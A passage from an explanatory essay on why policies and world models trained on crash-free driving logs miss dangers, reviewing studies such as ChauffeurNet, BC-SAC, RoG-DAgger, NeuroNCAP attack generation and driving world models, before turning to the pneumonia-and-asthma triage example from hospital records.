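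The first half of such a curve shows a car leaving its lane for no reason. The second half shows it returning from a wrong position to the human's path, which is the kind of recovery missing from the log. Each altered example had one tenth of the weight of a real one, to keep the policy from learning to leave its lane.

Some of the curves run through other cars or over the kerb. The team kept these, because they were the only collisions available, and added a penalty for overlap with other road users:

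L_collision = (1 / WH) Σ B_k(x, y) · Obj_k(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels, and the sum runs over all the pixels. B_k(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover a given pixel at step k. Obj_k(x, y) is 1 if another road user covers that pixel at step k and 0 if not. If the picture measures 400 by 400 pixels and the policy gives an 80% probability to each of 50 pixels (2 square metres) that belong to a parked car, the penalty is 0.8 × 50 / 160,000 = 0.00025. A similar term penalises leaving the road.

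On the original log, this penalty would soon have no effect on training. The human driver never hit anything, so once the network copies the human fairly well, its predicted path doesn't overlap with anything and the penalty is zero. The altered paths keep producing overlaps, so the penalty continues to affect training.

Imitation and the penalty also conflict when a fitted curve passes through a car, because imitation rewards the network for copying the crash while the penalty discourages it. Bansal and colleagues tried halving the weight of imitation in every example, but found that switching imitation off in a random half of the examples worked better around parked cars.

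The table compares the versions on two tests, each with 20 variations. In one, the car had to pass a parked vehicle. In the other, it approached a bend from a slightly wrong position and heading.

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never |
| With altered paths | Hit it about half the time | Half the time |
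| With altered paths and penalties | Hit it about half the time | Half the time |
| The same, imitation at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always |
| The same, imitation off in half the examples | Hit it 10% of the time | Always |

Examples of recovery taught the policy to recover, but to learn to go around a parked car it also needed the penalties and a training scheme that kept imitation from outweighing them. Some of the remaining 10% may have been impossible to solve, since in the hardest variations the car approached too fast to get around the obstacle.

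The final version still had no general caution in unfamiliar situations. When it approached a slow car from behind at a much higher speed, it sometimes tried to go around and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues list this kind of overaggressive behaviour in new and rare situations as a known failure. The model drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but it did not yet match conventional planning software.

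On 10,000 recorded examples, the plain clone predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version did, so a test on recorded data would have favoured the wrong policy. The final version's better driving showed only in a *closed-loop test*, in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next.

Plain cloning can do well when there are no other road users. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The network drove for hours without a collision when it was alone on the road. This is one author's observation, without a controlled test, and each recording began slightly off the centre of the lane, so the data contained some small recoveries. Still, it suggests that compounding steering errors are easier to deal with than other road users.

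### A reward for keeping clear

Four years after ChauffeurNet, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined Waymo's logs with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Their log covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy, called BC-SAC, maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first term is the discounted reward that the policy collects by driving in the simulator. The second is ordinary cloning, which favours the actions the human took, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Cloning guides the policy where the log has many similar situations, but only the reward guides it where the log has none.

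The reward covers only safety. Its term for other vehicles is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest one. The penalty is therefore zero at one metre or more, 0.7 at 30 centimetres and 1 on contact. ChauffeurNet's overlap penalty began only at contact, so it did not penalise near misses. A second term penalises driving close to the edge of the road in the same way.

Lu and colleagues also chose which segments to train on. People labelled about 86,000 examples by whether Waymo's planning software had a collision or near miss when it re-drove the scene in simulation. It did in about 5,600 of them. A classifier trained on these labels then ranked millions of ordinary segments by difficulty. The human drivers in the log had come through all of them safely, so the information about danger came from the planning software's mistakes in simulation.

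The next table shows the results of training on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human's. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains a policy in the simulator but has no safety reward.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
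| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed less than half as often as cloning. Over all segments its advantage was much smaller, and MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC, though by no more than the usual variation between training runs. This pattern would be expected if cloning works well only where the log has many examples. Training cloning on only the hardest 1% did not help. Its failure rate on such scenes was 7.66%, because it still needed a large quantity of ordinary driving to copy.

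### Training on critical moments only

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested Liu and Feng's recommended remedy for the curse of rarity, which is to train only on the critical moments. To make a driverless car's test harder, they trained the cars surrounding it, but not the driverless car itself.

At every step, their program makes a generous estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. It removes the steps with no such danger and joins the rest. In one example, a car cuts in and forces the driverless car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changes lane into it. Training treats the two manoeuvres as consecutive, so the credit for the crash reaches the first one without passing through the 28 uneventful steps between them.

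In a trial on a simulated three-lane motorway, a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for each crash it caused. The filter removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes by training on the remaining steps. An otherwise identical network trained on all the steps made no progress.

A test full of aggressive drivers exaggerates the crash rate, so Feng and colleagues weight each crash by how likely its events are in normal traffic compared with the test. If a reckless lane change occurs once in 10,000 opportunities in normal traffic and once in 10 in the test, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. In their basic experiment, the unweighted rate was about 3 crashes per 1,000 runs, compared with fewer than 2 per 10 million in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the test's estimate agreed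 with the one from normal traffic. A reliable estimate took about 91,000 runs with the trained, aggressive traffic and 190 million with normal traffic. When a real car drove among virtual traffic on two test tracks, 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other were enough, instead of more than 20 million.

Feng and colleagues left training the driver itself to later work. In one attempt, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) proposes disturbing a driving policy's observations during training mainly at critical moments, on the grounds that constant disturbance makes the policy needlessly cautious the rest of the time.

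### What the policy meets when it drives

Current driving models are much larger than ChauffeurNet and often work directly from camera images, but most still learn by copying recorded driving. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured how far the recordings used to train one such model, SimLingo, differ from what it encounters when driving in CARLA. They used *time-to-collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed course. SimLingo encountered far shorter times when it drove than its training data contained. Of the 68 failures they analysed, 53 were collisions.

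In one of these failures, a fire truck crosses a junction ahead, in full view of the camera. SimLingo keeps accelerating towards the junction and hits the truck. Zhong and colleagues think the likely reason is that cars crossed successfully at nearly all the junctions in its training data.

DAgger, the standard remedy, trains a policy on an expert's recommended actions. The expert here was PDM-Lite, a program with full knowledge of the simulated traffic. Zhong and colleagues let SimLingo crash, then checked what would have happened if the car had followed PDM-Lite's recommendations just beforehand. About 30% of the actions recommended in the last two seconds before a takeover still led to a predicted collision, rising to 43% in the last second. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking along its planned route, and by then braking was often too late. Training on these labels would have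 taught SimLingo actions that could not prevent a collision.

RoG-DAgger gives the expert more options by shifting the planned path sideways in 20-centimetre steps, up to 3 metres, and combining each shift with full braking or, at junctions, a reduced speed. A short simulation shows which combinations avoid the collision. The expert considers only road users visible to SimLingo's camera, because the learner can't be taught to react to a car it can't see.

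The program uses the same simulation to decide when to take over. If full braking would prevent the collision, SimLingo keeps control. If braking would fail but a swerve would work, and the collision is less than a second away, the expert takes over. The recordings therefore include rescues made shortly before a crash would have become unavoidable. A separate set of runs lets SimLingo crash and keeps the two seconds before and after. These runs have to be separate because takeovers prevent the crashes they are meant to record, just as safety drivers prevent crashes on the road.

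Training on about 51,000 of these samples, mixed with some of the original data, raised SimLingo's success rate on the Bench2Drive test from 67% to 74%. On routes about ten times longer, its driving score doubled from 22 to 44. Conventional DAgger with PDM-Lite left the success rate at 67%. Using only the data from after takeovers raised it to just 68%, so most of the gain depended on including the moments before them.

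RoG-DAgger's expert was a better teacher than PDM-Lite, even though it drove worse. It successfully completed 82% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 92% for PDM-Lite, partly because it had to work with SimLingo's restricted view.

Some of what SimLingo learned carried over to new dangers. In a test with unfamiliar objects and situations, its success rate rose from 55% to 66%. It learned to stop in front of a completely blocked road, which the training routes did not include, whereas before it had often driven into the obstacle without slowing down. This is fairly clear evidence that the original policy had not learned what was dangerous, although all of it comes from a simulator.

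### Cars that the planner sees and hits

NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test that puts a driving model on a collision course with another car in realistic scenes reconstructed from camera recordings. The other car may be stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to examine why two recent models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, collide.

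Seyam and colleagues checked whether each model had detected the other car before a collision, counting a car as detected if the model picked it up in at least half of the observations at distances of 5 to 35 metres. DiffusionDrive had detected the other car before 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive before 95.8%. DiffusionDrive handled most stationary cars but crashed in half of the runs where a car came from the side, although it detected those cars most reliably. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in planning. Their test does not separate a bad plan from a bad forecast of where the other car was going, so "planning" here covers everything that happens after detection.

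The researchers then generated crashes for each model to learn from. A search program adjusts the steering and acceleration of one other car until it is likely to hit the model's car. To do this efficiently, the program has to calculate how the model would respond to each small change. This is too slow with realistic video, because a 5.4-second clip takes about 1.4 hours to generate on a graphics processor. Seyam and colleagues therefore copied the part of the model that makes decisions and gave the copy the cars' positions directly instead of video. The search for 50 crashes took about 30 processor hours, and they turned only those 50 into video.

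Each crash also needs an example of how to avoid it. With the attacking car's path fixed, another program looks for the escape route that leaves the most room. If no route stays at least 4 metres clear after a one-second reaction time, the program discards the scene. This removed 15% of the attacks and kept the models from training on crashes that were already unavoidable.

The next table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP. Every method was allowed 50 scenes, and only the decision-making part of each model was retrained.

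| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Altered paths with recoveries, no attacking car | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Near misses not aimed at any model | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks on the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

ChauffeurNet-style recoveries helped only a little, which is consistent with ChauffeurNet's own difficulties around parked cars. DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive each improved most when trained on attacks designed for that same model. DiffusionDrive's improvement fell from 18.3 points to 6.7 when it trained on SparseDrive's attacks instead. SparseDrive lost much less when trained on DiffusionDrive's attacks, keeping about 12 of its 16 points.

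The search found different weaknesses in DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. Most attacks on DiffusionDrive involved cars cutting in, and almost none were head-on, while attacks on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking. If other models differ as much, a shared library of crashes will be of limited use, and developers may have to search again after each major change to a model.

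### The same scenes, two different results

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) describes a related method. The researchers start with a three-dimensional reconstruction of an ordinary recorded scene and send one of the real cars in it along a new path that meets the recorded driver's. A planning program then calculates how the driver could have swerved or braked. Of 1,060 attempts on 53 scenes, 979 gave a drivable collision path. After further selection and checks for image quality, 188 remained, and the researchers trained on 100 of them.

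SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The rate for UniAD, an older model, fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and its rate of collisions with oncoming cars rose. Yet on 20 generated scenes that UniAD hadn't trained on, the average distance between its planned position after three seconds and the correct one shrank from 16.8 metres to 2.0. As with ChauffeurNet, accurate predictions on fixed recordings did not guarantee good driving.

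Theocharous and colleagues suspect that the models' structure matters. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of possible paths, and they added nine evasive paths to the original 18. UniAD has no such set and had to fit the new behaviour into its existing parameters. Adding the paths alone made SparseDrive slightly worse, with a collision rate of 57.0%, so it also needed examples of when to use them.

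SparseDrive's starting rate was 52.7% in this study and 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues', although both used the same benchmark. The two studies must have run it differently, so only the changes within each study are informative. Theocharous and colleagues also report SparseDrive after the second of five rounds of training because its closed-loop results got worse after that. If they chose that round using NeuroNCAP itself, the figure of 28.2% is somewhat too favorable.

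### Do invented crashes resemble real ones?

In most of these simulations, other road users can't react. Lu and colleagues replayed everyone else's recorded movements, so a car behind would keep driving even if the policy's car had stopped in front of it. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions of this kind, more than any other type. A policy that trains on such crashes may learn to avoid behaviour that would be harmless in real traffic because the driver behind would brake.

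Attacking cars have the opposite fault, because they follow whatever path is most likely to cause a collision. Real drivers who cause crashes are usually careless, and their driving may look different from deliberate pursuit. Seyam and colleagues' scenes contain a single attacking car and no attacks by pedestrians or cyclists, and the video model that generated those scenes was trained on ordinary driving. CriticalScenes leaves out most rear-end collisions.

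Training scenes may not need to closely resemble the test. Seyam and colleagues' scripted scenes matched two of NeuroNCAP's three collision types, yet they helped less than attacks that weren't designed to look like the test. It seems to matter more that a scene exposes an error the model really makes and comes with a workable response. Both studies also rendered their training scenes with a different method from NeuroNCAP's, so the models were not just learning the quirks of one renderer.

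When measuring safety, it matters a great deal how closely simulated collisions resemble real ones. NeuroNCAP's collisions are invented too, and a model that halves its collision rate there may not halve it on the road. Feng and colleagues' weights partly address this by correcting for how often each event occurs, but they rely on an accurate model of normal traffic.

In *CRAFT*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat imagined outcomes as useful but biased. At each moment their driving policy considers several possible paths, and a simplified simulation scores them all, which gives plenty of feedback, including about crashes that never happen. They then have the policy drive one of the paths in the CARLA simulator and use the resulting collisions and traffic violations to correct the scores. They prove that the bias left in training shrinks as this correction becomes more accurate. All of this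 driving is simulated, though, and using the same method on public roads would require real collisions.

The smallest invented failures are changes to the policy's own path. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic safety score and replayed traffic to look for unsafe paths that stayed, on average, between 0.3 and 1 metre from the one the human took. They found at least one for 85.8% of their training samples. So even in ordinary driving, there is usually an unsafe path within a metre, on average, of the recorded one, and the log doesn't show it. They train the policy to avoid these paths while still copying the human. Its score on a set of difficult scenes rose to 40.4, about 4% above the best comparable model. The gain is modest, but its score on routine scenes was also slightly higher, at 93.3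 against 92.9.

### The cost in ordinary driving

Training a policy on dangerous situations can make it worse in other ways. BC-SAC covered 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, compared with 98% for the clone. Lu and colleagues found that a small additional reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse. On the test that includes unfamiliar situations, SimLingo's score on the familiar half fell from 82.6 to 80.2 after RoG-DAgger, although it completed slightly more of those routes successfully.

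With Seyam and colleagues' scenes, the planned paths in ordinary driving moved only a few centimetres further from the human's, and collision rates there did not rise. In the CriticalScenes study, SparseDrive's average error after three seconds of ordinary driving grew from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its collision rate at that point rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. One possible reason for the larger effect is that nearly half of its training frames were synthetic, compared with about one in seven for Seyam and colleagues. A path that differs from the human's isn't necessarily more dangerous, so the rise in collisions is a stronger sign that SparseDrive's ordinary driving got worse.

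Small losses in ordinary driving matter because it is much more common than dangerous encounters. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 includes a dangerous encounter, and that extra training halves the chance of crashing in it from 30% to 15%. Over 100,000 trips, that prevents 1.5 crashes. If the same training causes one additional crash in every 50,000 ordinary trips, it adds about two, and the car is less safe overall.

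Current tests could not detect such a change. Seyam and colleagues used 5,119 samples of ordinary driving. Even if these were independent trials and a model had no collisions in any of them, the rule of three would show only that its collision rate was below about 6 in 10,000 samples.

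## Driving simulators that learned only from safe endings

Seyam and colleagues used a video model trained on ordinary driving to turn their generated crashes into camera footage. If a simulator meant to supply missing crashes learns from a log without crashes, it can pick up the same gap and pass it on to any policy that relies on the simulator.

PROCO's learned simulator, or world model, predicted a robot's next state, but most driving world models generate video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes one called the *neutral world model* (NWM). The NWM takes one front-camera image and a planned path, given as four future positions of the car, and generates 25 frames covering about the next four seconds.

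During training, the program compresses a real clip, adds random noise, and adjusts the network to recover the clean clip from the noisy one, the first image, and the path. To generate a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it over 30 steps. Many futures could follow from the same image, and the network produces one that resembles the futures in its training data.

Such a model has two main uses. A car can generate a clip for each of several planned paths and drive the path whose clip scores best. A policy can also practise inside the simulation, where its mistakes do no damage. *DreamerAD* (2026) trained a driving policy this way. In the published examples, the policy collided with obstacles before this practice and stopped behind stationary vehicles afterwards.

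The world model is least reliable away from the recorded paths, and both uses can take the car there. In an example from *Deep SPI* (2025), the best plan inside a learned model does worse in reality than the policy that produced the log. Training makes this more likely because a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, as the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out.

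### Crashes that disappear

Suppose a log contains 1,000 recordings of a car approaching a pedestrian, and the driver brakes in time in all of them. The log doesn't show what happens if the car brakes too late or doesn't brake at all. To generate a clip in which the car doesn't brake, a world model trained on this log has to extrapolate from recordings that all end safely. The Wisconsin researchers call this *survivorship bias*, because the model learns about dangerous situations only from the ones that ended well.

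The test used 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a collection of real accident footage. In each video, the car carrying the camera was in a collision. The world models started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. They were given the image at that moment and the path the car really took, but not how anyone else would move. People who didn't know which model had made each clip then watched it and noted whether it contained a collision.

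Two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, rarely generated collisions. Even half a second before impact, Vista generated one in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%, compared with 86% for NWM.

Vista and GEM avoided the collisions in several ways. Most often, the camera car left its intended path, for example by stopping early. In other clips, the gap to the other vehicle never closed because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. Together, these two faults accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for each model. In one original scene, a van crossed in front of the car and a side collision followed, but in Vista's version the van disappeared.

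A single image doesn't show how fast a van is moving, so a world model has to guess the speed from its training data. Guessing a safe ending may be reasonable at two seconds but is much harder to defend at half a second, so the shortest interval is the most informative.

### Training on real accidents

NWM was trained on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, and on 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 clips of normal driving from MM-AU. Most of the footage showed cars going straight or standing still, so the researchers used every clip with a left or right turn five times. With these repeats, crash clips made up 41% of the training samples.

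They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual loss counts every part of the picture equally, so road and sky dominate it, although the outcome may depend on a pedestrian who fills a tiny part of the image. NWM's loss gives each position in the compressed video the weight

W = 1 + qA.

Here A is larger where another road user's bounding box lies, and q is 1 if the box is available for that frame and 0 if it isn't. The published formula scales A so that its squares add up to 1 in each channel of a compressed clip. The extra weight is therefore modest. If road users evenly cover 640 of a channel's 64,000 positions, each of those 640 gets a weight of about 1 + 1/√640, or 1.04. When the researchers prescribed the movements of other road users, the new loss made the generated clips follow those movements more closely, and it helped more with pedestrians than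 with vehicles. This fits the formula, which gives smaller road users more extra weight per position.

A model trained on so many crashes might also generate them where none occurred. To check, the researchers ran all three models on 50 collision-free clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes. NWM generated a false collision in 8% of the MM-AU clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On nuScenes, no model's rate exceeded 1%. NWM therefore doesn't generate a crash every time it gets dashcam footage that looks like MM-AU.

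These results don't isolate the effect of the crash clips, however. NWM had trained on other videos from the same collection as the test videos. The recorded path may also have revealed the outcome. The clips apparently run at six frames per second, and the four positions come from frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, counting from zero. When a clip starts half a second before impact, all four positions were recorded after the crash. NWM had trained on thousands of such paths and may have learned to recognise them.

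The collision-free clips don't rule this out, because their paths contain no impact. The collision-free clips from MM-AU also come from before the trouble starts in each video, so they test NWM on ordinary driving rather than on near misses, which are harder to tell from crashes.

### Why optimism favours the dangerous path

When a car chooses between paths that it hasn't driven yet, neither path can reveal how things will end. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests this kind of choice too. A program detects other road users in each generated clip, estimates their distance from the car and gives the path the score

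R = S × (5M + 5P + 2C) / 12.

S is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car during the four seconds. If somebody first comes that close after t seconds, S is t/8, so a near-contact after one second cuts the score by seven eighths. M measures how long everybody stays at least a metre away, and C measures comfort. P normally rewards progress, but it rewards slowing down if driving on would lead to a conflict in the world model.

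If the world model misses a collision, the dangerous path gets full marks on S and M, and P, which rewards progress, then favours that path over braking. In one scene, a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a van. With NWM's clips, driving on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98, but with Vista's, driving on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59. An optimistic world model thus makes the faster path more likely to be chosen, which is usually the wrong choice when a pedestrian is in front of the vehicle.

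That scene came from six trials on a controlled route in Wisconsin. Someone pulled the dummy across the road on a wheeled cart, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle, while a person drove the van at about 2 to 4 metres per second. The researchers took five images from before each crossing and five from during it. For each image, the world models had to choose between the path the driver took and an alternative. The alternative was to brake in the images from before the crossing, and to keep going in the images from during it.

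Before the crossing, Vista's clips led to the right choice every time, and NWM's did in 90% of cases. In all three of NWM's errors, the choice was to brake at the last image before the dummy moved. During the crossing, NWM's clips led to braking every time. Vista's optimistic clips did so in only 30% of cases, which is worse than tossing a coin without using a world model.

NWM had no training on footage from this van, which makes the result more convincing. The sample is small, though, because the thirty correct choices include closely related images from the same crossings. If they amount to only six independent tests, six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The researchers also applied NWM to recordings rather than letting it control the van, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate one four-second clip.

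The larger test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path against recorded traffic that can't react. The researchers selected 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies scored above 90 out of 100 and the other scored below 20. Using Vista's clips to choose between the policies gave an average score of 63.7, and using NWM's gave 78.3. Always choosing the better policy would have given 95.9.

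Since the failed paths scored between 0 and 20, choosing by coin toss would have averaged between 48 and 58. By the same figures, Vista's clips led to the better path in roughly six scenes out of ten and NWM's in roughly eight, so even an optimistic world model was of some use here.

A test with only two paths is also easy. Suppose a policy can choose between a safe path and ten dangerous ones that are all faster, and the world model correctly predicts each danger with a probability of 86%, independently of the others. It predicts all ten correctly with a probability of 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. In the other 78% of cases, it predicts that at least one dangerous path is safe, and the policy picks such a path because it is faster. A policy that trains inside the world model tries far more than ten paths, so it has more chances to find a danger that the model misses.

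### Reckless driving from a conventional simulator

Examples of dangerous driving can come from a simulator as well as from crash footage. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) took theirs from CARLA, the conventional simulator that Zhong and colleagues also used. They trained a world model on four million clips of real driving from the OpenDV dataset, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA. In some of the CARLA clips, a program chose the steering and speed at random, which can send the car off the road or into other vehicles without putting anyone at risk.

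The CARLA clips improved the world model even for ordinary driving. On 540 recordings from a Waymo dataset, Yang and colleagues measured how far the movement in generated clips departed from the prescribed path. The error was 0.86 for ReSim, 1.18 for a version without the CARLA clips and 1.89 for Vista, while real footage measured the same way gave 0.58. This matters for survivorship bias because Vista and GEM most often avoided collisions by leaving the prescribed path.

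To judge ReSim's clips, Yang and colleagues trained a second network on CARLA drives and their penalties for collisions and other faults. Unlike some networks that score robot behaviour, it therefore did not learn mostly from successes. They then tested ReSim and this network together on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. The table shows their results beside those from Wisconsin. The columns use different scenes and policies, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

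| How the path was chosen | ReSim's test | NWM's test |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same policy | 47.7 or 47.2 | – |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 | – |
| Vista | 59.2 | 63.7 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 | – |
| ReSim | 74.1 | – |
| NWM | – | 78.3 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 | 95.9 |

Vista did better than either policy alone but worse than simply averaging the two paths, which needs no simulator at all.

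The cleanest comparison in either study is between ReSim trained with and without the CARLA clips, because little else changed. The reckless driving in those clips added 4.4 points. ReSim led Vista by 14.9 points, so about 10 of those points came from other differences, such as the network or the way ReSim scored the clips. NWM's lead over Vista may also come partly from differences other than its crash footage.

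Yang and colleagues showed a policy driving inside ReSim's generated video but left training one there to future work. Their results are therefore about choosing between finished plans, much like NWM's.

Random steering mostly shows the results of the car's own mistakes. Real accident footage also shows other people's mistakes, but nobody can choose which ones. The carmaker Xiaomi tries to cover both kinds of mistake in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). Its engineers disturbed the car's own driving in one set of CARLA clips and that of an added nearby car in another. Because CARLA offers a limited range of scenes, they also used a video generator to add hazards to 10,000 real driving clips. They checked the written instructions for plausible reaction times and braking distances, then reviewed the resulting videos by hand. These checks are necessary because a video generator may also have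 learned from drives that ended safely.

A world model can also show a crash but get its physics wrong. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) compares models using simulated collisions and 12,000 videos of real traffic incidents. Both small and large models made notable physics errors, and measures of how realistic a video looks largely failed to detect them.

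### Scenes that Waymo's cars never met

Waymo announced a world model in February 2026 that draws on a third source, general video. It builds on Genie 3, then Google DeepMind's most advanced general-purpose world model, which had been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements its cars rely on. Engineers can change a scene with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users or send the car along a different route.

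The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a truck facing the wrong way. General video can teach a simulator what such things look like, even if no Waymo car has ever recorded them. It is less clear whether the video also teaches it how such encounters would really end. The examples show hazards around the Waymo car, and none of the captions mentions a collision involving it.

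Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in simulation and that the new model will prepare it for rare situations. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. It doesn't say how often the model shows a crash when one is about to happen, or how often it shows one that wouldn't happen. It also doesn't say whether the software is trained on the generated scenes or only tested in them, or whether either use has made the cars safer.

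Such figures would be useful for floods, for example. According to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's recall notice, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), covers up to 3,791 driving systems. The software could slow the car and then continue into standing water. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive in bad weather and updated their maps.

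The recall documents quoted by ABC7 News describe a car that may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, much as SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive detected most of the cars they hit. Generating a convincing flood is therefore not enough, because the car must also respond to it safely. The recall doesn't show that the world model failed, since Waymo hasn't said whether it used simulated floods to train or test the recalled software.

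Waymo also presents its model as a way to answer "what if" questions about recorded drives, such as whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of doing this can leave out a car that was in the original drive. In one of the paper's simulated drives, a red car emerges from a side street. When a world model was given the images from before that moment and a different path for the camera car, the red car never appeared, because nothing in those images showed that it was coming.

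The two world models they tested often left out events in this way. They recovered many of the missing events by copying whatever the real recording shows into the new camera view and letting the model fill in the rest. They did not test Waymo's model, but their result means that a "what if" simulation may look safe only because the model left out the danger, even if its training data contained plenty of crashes.

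### How many crashes to include

Adding crashes until the world model stops missing them makes it show too many. Suppose that one in 100 pedestrians who walk towards the kerb steps out in front of the car. If the log contains only the other 99, a world model that copies it faithfully will never show anyone stepping out. If engineers then add crash clips until these make up 41% of such scenes, the model will show someone stepping out 41% of the time instead of 1%. A car that relied on that figure would brake for almost everyone near a kerb.

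Feng and colleagues corrected for a similar distortion by weighting each simulated crash by how common its events are in normal traffic. A score based on one generated clip per path, as in the Wisconsin tests, has no such correction. If the clip shows a collision that happens only once in 100 cases, that collision counts as much as a certain one.

*Jev with Foresight* (2026) explicitly balances missed dangers against false alarms. Its world model predicts the time to a collision instead of a video, and the researchers subtracted a one-second safety margin from that time, chosen using separate validation data. In recordings of human drivers, the model detected 93% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10% of safe ones. A much simpler rule assumes that every vehicle keeps its present velocity. It learns nothing from past endings, so it can't pick up a bias towards safe ones. This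 rule detected about as many dangers as the model but raised false alarms for 17% of safe actions.

A low false-alarm rate can still be too high for everyday driving. An hour contains 900 four-second stretches. If a world model falsely predicted a collision in 1% of them, a car that relied on it would brake unnecessarily nine times an hour, with other drivers close behind. Even no false alarms on the 100 nuScenes clips would show only that the rate is below about 3%, or 27 false alarms an hour.

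## Hospital records: pneumonia triage and sepsis treatment

Unlike driving logs, hospital records contain many deaths. About 11% of the patients in the pneumonia data described below died, as did 19% of those in the main sepsis data set. The records don't show which patients would have died without treatment, or how treatments that no doctor tried would have worked. Treatment is an intervention, like a safety driver's takeover, but its effects are harder to spot in the data because doctors treat nearly everyone in some way and give the most treatment to the patients in the most danger. A program that learns from these records can therefore rate a dangerous condition as harmless or a helpful drug as deadly.

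### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared the candidate methods. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained why the project rejected the most accurate method. They also reanalysed one of the project's datasets.

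That dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Each record lists 46 facts, such as age, temperature, earlier illnesses and X-ray findings, but not the treatment that followed. The most accurate models were neural networks. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The networks reached 0.86 on another of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact. Their lead on the pneumonia dataset was only about 0.02.

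The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls taking this rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Most patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, or even into intensive care, and this care had lowered their risk below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

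If the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks almost certainly had too. A hospital that used the networks' predictions to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had made their risk look low.

### How a higher risk becomes a lower one

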